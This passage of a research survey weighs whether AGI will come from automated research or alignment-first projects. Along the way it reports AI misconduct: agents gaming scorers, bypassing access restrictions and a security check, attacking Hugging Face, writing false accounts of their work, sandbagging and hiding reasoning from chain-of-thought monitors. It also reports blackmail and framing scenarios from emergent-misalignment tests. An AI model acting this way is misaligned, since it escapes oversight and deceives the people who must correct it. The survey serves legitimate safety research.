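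Researchers can also study how behaviour generalises from easier cases to harder ones. Suppose they can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2, but not 3. They train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. This fails if the model is scheming, because it can behave well where people can check and badly elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues add that good results on levels 1 and 2 can't confirm that the model will do well on level 3, since nobody can mark its answers there.

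Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to improve ways of judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them. They could also keep recent results in a specialised field out of a model's training data and see whether non-specialists can use the model to rediscover them. Both tests have known answers, so researchers could run thousands of them.

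The plan depends on how much conceptual research people need to do before they can trust the first automated researchers. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual advances, though he accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgement one of the main places where the plan could fail. Their objection is strong because a safety case has to combine all the other evidence, and people still have to decide what the results prove, even after more experiments.

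Scheming systems could also sabotage research, or withhold good ideas while appearing to do their best. Carlsmith would use such systems only as a frightening last resort, and only for work that people can check thoroughly. He thinks even successful automation would need extra time, which means holding back AI capabilities.

### Training for truth-seeking

Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) describes another proposal, which is meant to work without people knowing the answers. Graders reward an AI for how it investigates a question, including whether it identifies the important uncertainties and changes its mind when the evidence changes. The graders use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment. The developer trains several such agents under slightly different conditions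 and later asks them, as a panel, whether to release a model.

Clymer suggests testing the method by training agents only on data from before 2020. If they can forecast later events better than people and make discoveries that scientists made after that date, their way of reasoning probably works. But these tests only measure whether an agent can find the truth, and an agent that passes may still tell people something else.

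The proposal therefore requires that the system isn't badly misaligned at the start and doesn't become so as its work gets harder. An agent whose real goal is human approval would seek the truth during training, when graders reward it, and could stop when flattery worked better. Clymer accepts that developers need separate research to rule this out. He thinks agents only have to be about as earnest as the people they replace, and that they could then monitor and correct each other.

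One commenter objects that many systems would be neither earnest nor plotting. Their goals might be vague or changeable, like those of a person who quits law to become a monk, and a group of such agents might drift toward outcomes nobody intended. Clymer replies that people are also inconsistent, yet human institutions often correct themselves. But those institutions developed over centuries among people with similar minds, so they are limited evidence that groups of AI systems would correct themselves too.

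The alignment of the systems that begin the research may be less of a problem than later drift. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic's staff, judges most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but, as its title suggests, doesn't treat this as settling the matter for more capable systems. Truth-seeking could make a trustworthy system more useful for alignment research, but it can't show that the system is trustworthy.

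### What automated researchers have done

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can speed up alignment research as they speed up work on their successors. The company had a team of AI agents work on the problem from the Superalignment experiment, which was how a weak model can train a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, who by then worked at Anthropic, describe the results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

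They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score).

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

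The methods didn't always work in other settings. The team tried two of them on other data, and one failed on code. Another brought no clear gain when the team used it to train Claude Sonnet 4. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answers were correct.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

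| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure |
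| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal, against the user's wishes |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their findings. Each proposed method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents couldn't use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

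A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. A method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closed 75% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

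The agents made progress on all ten failures. In every case, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures.

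Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had normally distributed random errors in their scores, the highest score would be too high by more than 2.5 standard deviations on average.

For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

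In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. This is close to one link in Gao's chain, but the two models were almost equally capable. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Petri provided both the target and the final score.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

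No outside group seems to have published a replication by late 2026, although the code is public. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already reported that an AI agent could reduce failures such as sycophancy, but their work came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme. The first version of the August report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

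The agents had a score to improve for every failure, so the experiment shows that AI can do alignment research when the research resembles capability research. It doesn't show whether AI can discover an unknown failure or judge whether a model would behave well when it could escape. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

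They warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempted fix for them would need a long test. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to try 150 methods, compared with at most two days in this experiment.

### Keeping people in the research

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster argue that companies should build AI that does research with people, from choosing problems to interpreting results, and stop aiming for AI that improves itself alone. They argue that this would be faster because people and AI currently have different strengths, and safer because people could redirect the work at every stage. They also argue that companies could train models to collaborate better, as they have trained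 them to code better.

Their paper includes no experiment, and the results from 2026 give only limited support for the claim about speed. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Wen and colleagues found that giving agents different broad directions helped a lot, while requiring a fixed sequence of steps made the results worse. Anthropic found that waiting for people also takes time when its staff direct agents.

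These results don't refute Weston and Foerster, because a single idea at the start of a run is very limited collaboration, and the agents weren't specially trained to work with people. Both experiments also depended on human researchers to choose the problem and build the tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck. People may therefore still be essential for creating a good score, even if they add little once it exists.

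The claim about safety is more plausible, but a person in the loop helps only if they can recognise mistakes. Wen and colleagues could still understand their agents' methods much faster than they could have invented them. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. Reviewers would then have to approve work they didn't understand or take much longer to study it. If they took longer, alignment research would keep pace with capability research only if the company slowed that too.

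## How safe an AGI from the research path would be

If alignment research can't keep up, the safety of an AGI from the research path will depend largely on what its training happens to teach it. Some researchers have hoped that training on mathematics and science would be unusually safe, because the system would never need to learn about people. Others expect a system rewarded only for results to learn to get those results by any available means.

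### A system that knows nothing about people

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, discussed a design he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The developer would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields and inspect its internal activity to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. Such a model might become extremely good at science and still be bad at tricking people, because it would have learned little about how they behave.

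Hubinger drew on *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), in which Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant explain why an AGI that models people could be harder to check. Suppose a city wants an AGI to design a transit system. Engineers first test the AGI on invented cities, and its designs look good. If the AGI models only transport, the designs are probably as good as they look, but if it can also predict what engineers will approve, it may have found designs that only look good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that their marks go up but become a worse guide to what they know.

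Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 designs are good and the engineers approve all of those. If they also approve 10% of the 90 bad ones, 19 designs pass and about half of them are good. If the AGI can tailor its bad designs so that equally careful engineers approve 60% of them, 64 pass and only about one in six is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming mistakes. An AGI that accidentally pursued puzzle solving without limit would be dangerous, but one that knew what people value and pursued the opposite because of a sign error could be much worse. And a system that predicts people accurately would need little change to manipulate them.

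They accept that human models are hard to avoid. Even abstract puzzles carry some information about the people who set them, and modelling people may be the best way to do many jobs. It is also unclear how a superhuman theorem prover with no idea of what people want would lead to a better future.

Hubinger himself raises several objections to STEM AI. A model that considers only its assigned problems could still build another model that considers the outside world. He also thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably have goals that conflict with people's. Developers would therefore have to keep it from planning towards goals at all, or at least from caring about the later consequences of its answers.

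STEM AI's uses would also be limited, although Hubinger thinks its advances in areas such as protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything from other forms of advanced AI. It couldn't help align its successors, because its safety depends on it never modeling people. None of the other ten proposals has this drawback. STEM AI might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI much easier to build, without leaving the world any better prepared to make that AI safe.

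Byrnes has a similar complaint about a "mathematician AGI" that knows everything about mathematics and nothing about the real world. It might examine its own construction and guess that somebody built it. More importantly, he doesn't see how people would use it. They would get some wonderful proofs, but other groups would keep working towards an AGI that does understand the world.

An AI mathematician of this kind would also not meet most definitions of AGI, since it couldn't do the work of a lawyer or a manager. So even if STEM AI were perfectly safe, the first AGI would probably be a different kind of system.

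### Proofs that don't depend on trust

In arguing for formal methods, Szegedy claims that machine-checked reasoning makes AI safer. This argument doesn't require a system to be ignorant of people. A proof checker applies the same rules whether a proof's author is honest, careless or hostile. People could therefore run a program from an AI they don't trust, as long as the AI also proves that the program does what they asked.

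As in ARIA's programme, the proof covers only what people wrote down. Suppose they ask for a sorting program and specify only that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, so they also have to require that the output contain the same items as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write down everything people want from a hospital's computer system.

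A valid proof also doesn't show what the system did while searching for it, so formal methods can make a system's results trustworthy without making the system itself safe. If an AI broke into another company's computers to get more processing power and then found a correct proof, the checker would still accept the proof.

### What companies built instead

AlphaProof, which can only write Lean tactics, is the well-known system closest to STEM AI. But the systems arguably closest to AGI are language models. Companies train them first on human text and then on problems whose answers can be checked, and then give them tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run programs.

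Current models have learned from novels, psychology textbooks and accounts of fraud, so they know a great deal about how people think and what fools them. Training on human preferences adds a reward model, which is a model of human approval, the example Kumar and Garrabrant gave of a human model. The argument that an AGI from the research path would be safe because it knows nothing about people therefore doesn't apply to existing systems. A company could start again without human text, but it would lose the reasoning in ordinary language behind the best mathematical results.

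Szegedy's argument holds up better, because people can still check a formal proof from a model they don't trust, and a proof checker is much harder to fool than a human judge. Limits on tools also help, because a model that can only write Lean can't send an email. But these protections work only while a model is doing formal work with restricted tools, and an AGI would spend most of its time on other tasks.

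Training on human text also has some safety advantages. A model that understands people can often work out what an incomplete instruction means, which a model trained only on mathematics could not. It can also do alignment research, so one of Hubinger's main objections no longer applies. Because it reasons in ordinary language, people can read its reasoning and look for signs of trouble.

### How rewards for results teach cheating

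A verifier checks only the result, not how the model reached it. Suppose a model has to write a function that tells whether a year is a leap year, and the tests use 1900, 2023 and 2024. An honest solution applies the rules about dividing by 4, 100 and 400, while a dishonest one answers yes for 2024 and no for every other year. Both pass the tests and get the full reward, although the second is wrong about 2028. More blatantly, the model could end the program before the tests run, so that no failure appears.

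GRPO can strengthen the habit of cheating on hard problems, because successes are rare and each one has a large effect on training. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, and only by cheating, training makes cheating much more likely. If the problem is impossible, training can reward only cheating.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behavior. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe that study and their own replication of it in *Shallow Beliefs*. They write that Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that had loopholes, and that some of the training prompts hinted at the loopholes. Anthropic then tested the models in quite different situations. Models that had learned to cheat reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Researchers call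 this spread from one narrow fault to many others emergent misalignment.

Jose and Stastny adapted two of their tests from Anthropic's study and a later replication. In one, the model learns that a company is about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In the other, the model is a trading assistant whose role will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules, and it can frame a colleague by inventing a violation.

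Anthropic's most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. One such instruction read, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating did not spread to other kinds of misconduct, probably because the model no longer connected cheating with being a bad actor. Similarly, a boxer who hits an opponent in the ring doesn't learn to hit people in the street.

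For their replication, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so an honest program would fail. The prompt gave hints about how to cheat. The models that learned to cheat did so nearly every time by the end of training and became clearly more misaligned. Models trained with an inoculation prompt ended up about as well aligned as those that had never learned to cheat. When the researchers closed the loopholes, the rise in misalignment disappeared too. This supports part of Szegedy's case, since a model has no opportunity to learn to cheat if it can't fool the verifier.

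They also tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, while the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would have been about 1 in 126. A model's answers can therefore match the desired belief in every test, and later training can still make it more misaligned.

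The remedy may be unreliable. Jose and Stastny mention another outside replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts in the models it tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns in its full title that common interventions can hide the problem "behind contextual triggers", so a model seems fixed until a particular situation brings the behaviour back.

These experiments also made cheating unusually easy to learn. Most training problems have honest solutions, and developers don't normally hint at loopholes. The results show how cheating can spread once a model has learned it thoroughly, but not how often ordinary training on mathematics and code has this effect.

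### Persistence and resources

Training an AI to do hard research might itself make it dangerous. A system that stops at the first obstacle will rarely solve an open problem, so the training rewards persistence. More computing power, data and access help with nearly any problem, which gives a persistent system a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes. Hubinger had such goals in mind when he predicted that the best STEM AIs would come into conflict with people.

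An AI that does only pure theory can still benefit from more resources. A human mathematician can work for years with a pencil, but AlphaProof solved many more problems when it had extra computing time. It never tried to take over Google's computers to get that time, because it could only take steps in a proof, and people decided how much computing power it got. Its example is therefore reassuring about a theorist with no way to act on the world, but not about a language model with tools.

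In 2026, OpenAI had a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods. It disproved a conjecture in pure mathematics by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. But OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same model acted against instructions when staff used it for other work.

In one test, staff told the model to share its results only on an internal channel. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its internet access and posted the results on a public website, following the instructions for the public contest it was working on. Earlier models had given up. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and deliberately got around a security check that had stopped it.

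OpenAI attributes much of the problem to persistence, which gives a model more chances to do something unwanted. Its existing tests, designed for shorter tasks, had missed the behaviour. The company paused access and built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the outcome was not. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks and that training them to remember helped. Forgetting may therefore explain some of the disobedience, but it can't explain a deliberate attempt to get around a security check.

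A model that can persist at a task for hours or days will not necessarily want lasting power. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued in June 2026 that companies were running reinforcement learning on tasks that lasted a week at most. He thought models would naturally learn to pursue short-term rewards rather than the ambitious long-term goals that would make them seek power. An attack the following month provided an unusually detailed test of this view.

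### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

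The cheating usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible by mistake. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the right answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, a check OpenAI had never switched on, so they looked for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

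This broadly fits Shah's prediction, since the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of a plan to gain lasting power. It also resembles the experiments on reward hacking, in which the tests were wrong and could be passed only by cheating. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assignment, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

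The investigators found little evidence of hostility towards people. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Yet at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained false accounts of what an agent had done. These were small, obvious experiments meant to prepare a way to fool the scorer. A human investigator would have relied on the same records, so a technique for fooling the scorer could also deceive people.

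Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, found the attack far more serious than she had expected. She personally thinks agents will probably soon be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that if they try, they could eventually gain control of how it builds new models. To do that, they would have to hide from people for much longer, and the agents in July hardly tried to hide. The attack is evidence that training can produce determined, coordinated cheating, but it is much weaker evidence about whether agents would try to keep control.

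### Reasoning that people can read

The investigators could say so much about the agents' motives because the agents wrote down their reasoning. The text a model produces while working on a problem, before it acts or answers, is called its chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading this text gives developers a valuable way to notice an intention to misbehave. They also called this method fragile and asked companies to consider how their design decisions might affect it.

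In March 2026, the protection offered by reading models' chains of thought looked fairly secure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. A model that can't control its chain of thought will struggle to keep a bad intention out of it.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability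 compared with earlier models.

Part of the concern is that Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and can therefore do more computation before it produces any text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. If other companies adopt the technique and extend it, the reasoning of later models could become completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

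OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could improve the second. The research path relies heavily on all of these methods. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect indicators of monitorability but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

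Outside tests show the same trend. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening in models the institute had tested before their release.

Readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a British test in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has explained the difference, though the chain of thought may have made bad actions look reasonable. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison included. In other tests, reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed.

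An older experiment reported by Exame suggests how training on results could contribute to misleading reasoning. Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint in the question. The models often left the hint out of their reasoning and invented an argument for the wrong answer.

### The developers' own assessments

Developers have evidence that their newest models are fairly safe. OpenAI reports that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct. It evaded monitors mainly when testers asked it to, and the company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. Anthropic still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", and its automated researchers have reduced known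 failures in small models.

Astra is better at mathematics and code than Sol and, by OpenAI's measurements, better behaved. These results count against the idea that training on checkable problems inevitably makes models more dangerous as they become more capable. If alignment training can improve behaviour faster than reward hacking damages it, an AGI from the research path could be reasonably safe even if it didn't come from an alignment-first project.

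However, the number of flags could have halved either because Astra misbehaved half as often or because it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught half as large a share. The second explanation is a real possibility for a model that leaves more incriminating information out of its reasoning. OpenAI's other alignment tests make it less likely that better concealment explains the whole improvement.

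Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. Exame reports on a November 2026 OpenAI study of six models. In one test, the models wrote that they might be under evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real coding work. These numbers include only suspicions that a model wrote down, and a test designed to tempt a model may look more artificial than ordinary work. Still, a developer can't assume that a model's behaviour in such a test predicts its behaviour in real work.

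An accurate assurance can leave out the most important events. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access to its long-running model several weeks earlier. Just over a week before that statement, its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The statement may have been true, because it covered only the internal use of one model and the attack began in tests, but it would have given readers the wrong impression of how well OpenAI's agents were behaving.

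Outside investigators can correct some of this, but they depend on the company for access. METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. According to Exame, OpenAI for a time asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process full chains of thought, and AISI said this made its tests less effective and harder to compare.

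METR's investigation and OpenAI's published test results cannot establish whether the research path produces this behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such causes after serious incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misconduct. Better verifiers could remove much of the danger if badly designed problems taught the agents to cheat. But if the cheating came from the persistence that lets a model solve open problems, developers would find it much harder to remove without making the model worse at research.

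## What the evidence says about which path comes first

The first AGI might come from neither automated research nor alignment work. It might come from companies that automate ordinary office work one job after another, as Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025, or from a small group that discovers a different way for machines to learn. In the second case, most of the evidence about current language models would have little bearing on the first AGI.

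### A different kind of algorithm

Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AGI to resemble the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that no amount of reinforcement learning or extra tools will supply it. His main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million units with much the same structure, yet learns languages, mathematics and how to run a company. The genome that specifies the brain is small, so the cortex's learning algorithm can't be very complicated, but nobody knows how it works.

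If somebody found out how to build a brain-like system, Byrnes guesses that training it from scratch to human level would take about one gaming graphics chip. Progress would also look very sudden, because the system would be unimpressive until it was close to human level and far better soon afterwards. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Byrnes estimates that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, which fifteen people could do in two years. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems do most of the research and the same step takes millions of person-years.

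Byrnes argues that such a valuable algorithm could have gone unfound because simple ideas can be very hard to find. He suggests that the Riemann Hypothesis might have an elegant proof that people had missed despite a $1 million prize. If the proof that Claude and Levent Alpoge reported in November 2026 holds, a language model has helped to solve that problem. Byrnes expects language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools help, but a valid proof would make it more plausible that language models could do much more. An AGI built on an algorithm that Claude discovered would be a product of automated research, even if it wasn't a language model.

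Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, also thinks language models are the wrong route. He wants machines to learn how the world works mainly from video and other sensory data. In his approach, one network s turns an observation into a summary, and another, P, predicts the summary of what will happen after an action. If x is the present scene, a the action and y the result, training reduces the distance

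‖P(s(x), a) − s(y)‖.

The system doesn't have to predict every leaf on a tree, because the summary can leave out such details. Giving everything the same summary would make prediction trivial, so training must prevent this. To plan, the system predicts the results of various actions and picks those that bring it closest to its goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could make a robot arm pick up and move objects in a laboratory that wasn't in its training data.

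LeCun would also build fixed limits into the planning so that the system rejects harmful actions. His approach is therefore partly an attempt at safe design, but someone would have to define harm precisely, a difficulty it shares with Safeguarded AI. Moving objects with a robot arm is also a very long way from AGI.

### What each path predicted

| Path | What we should have seen by late 2026 | What happened |
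|---|---|---|
| Research path | Large gains in mathematics and code, AI speeding up AI research, and the skills spreading to other work | Large gains and faster research, but uneven spread to other work |
| Broad commercial automation | Rapid sales growth, training on office tasks, and AI researchers no easier to replace than other staff | Rapid sales growth and some training on realistic tasks, but no good comparison of researchers with other staff |
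| New algorithm from a small group | Language models reaching a limit, and nothing impressive from the small group | No clear limit, and nothing close to AGI from such a group |
| Alignment-first project | A safe design that gains general abilities | Guardrails, methods for bounded tasks, and no released model from SSI |

Evidence favours one path over another only if that path made it more likely. In terms of odds,

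new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence on path A) / (chance of the evidence on path B).

Suppose someone starts with even odds between the research path and broad commercial automation. They think the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening on the research path and a 70% chance on the commercial one. The breakthroughs raise the odds of the research path only from even to 9:7, or about 56%. These numbers are invented, but the two chances can't be very far apart, since a company that mainly wants office customers also has good reasons to train its models on mathematics and code.

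Revenue is similarly ambiguous evidence. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier. Broad commercial automation would produce rapid revenue growth, but the revenue also pays for the chips and researchers that the research path needs.

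The companies' hiring also fits both paths. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI in March, while research made up 12% and 7%. Many of the sales jobs involve helping customers fit AI into their business. But OpenAI was also looking for researchers to work on self-play, and Anthropic was hiring people to build realistic environments in which models practise long tasks. Job advertisements don't show how many people a company already employs, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none.

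The uneven results on transfer are more useful for telling the two paths apart. If practice at proofs and programs doesn't reliably improve other work, companies will have to train models for many occupations more or less directly, as the commercial path predicts. But those experiments used small models. It would also help to know whether AI can replace an AI researcher before it can replace an accountant. Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads, but nobody seems to publish a similar estimate for accounting.

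Byrnes expects a new type of AI to look irrelevant until two years or less before superintelligence, so the lack of visible results from small groups is hardly evidence against him. It doesn't support him much either, because we would also see no results if no such algorithm were within reach. The progress of language models is a better test. Byrnes says they are nowhere near founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year without human help, and he expects that they never will be. Claude Fable 5.2's impressive plan for a business earning $20,000 doesn't refute him, but if later models build large companies by themselves, he will have been wrong about their limits.

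SSI has not released a model, but that is also consistent with either success or failure, since a company that plans only one product might keep quiet until that product is ready. The other alignment-first projects have published more, and so far their work is meant to restrain AI systems or to guarantee safety in narrow tasks. That work is useful, but its focus makes these projects seem unlikely to produce an AGI in the next few years.

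### People and papers

The number of people working on alignment is easier to estimate than their chances of success. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on related work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimates are based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research, plus what the author calls an intuitive guess for each organisation.

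The count probably misses many people inside companies. It lists 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one commenter believed DeepMind's team already had more than 40. Another noticed that the author had always revised earlier totals upward, and suggested the latest might be 50–100% too low.

Broader definitions produce much larger numbers. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that everyone focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A tally linked to the column lists 373 people at four laboratories, about 3.4% of their staff, while OpenAI alone reportedly has around 200. If "safety" includes people who remove abusive content or write policy, a company can easily have ten times as many safety staff as alignment researchers.

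Few of these people are trying to build a safe AGI from the start. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists ten technical staff at LawZero, one at ARIA and one, Byrnes, working on brain-like AGI. It doesn't include SSI. Most of the others study, test or improve models that large companies build, so even the low total greatly overstates the number working on alignment-first designs.

Published papers show a similar pattern. A language model classified nearly 56,000 papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019 by title and abstract, and labeled 4.2% as AI safety. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure excludes one conference later in the year. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and only 27 were about agent foundations, the kind of theory MIRI worked on. The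 count excludes rejected papers, reports and most essays, where much alignment research appears.

It is even harder to tell from publications how companies divide their own research. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. The safety share rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, but the analysis missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. More importantly, companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so safety can make up a much larger share of their publications than of their research.

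### Money and computing power

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), published by the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists giving by the main philanthropic funders, which adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but that budget covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The totals also count some money twice because funders give to one another. A stricter count in *AI safety philanthropic capital* implies only about $217 million for 2025.

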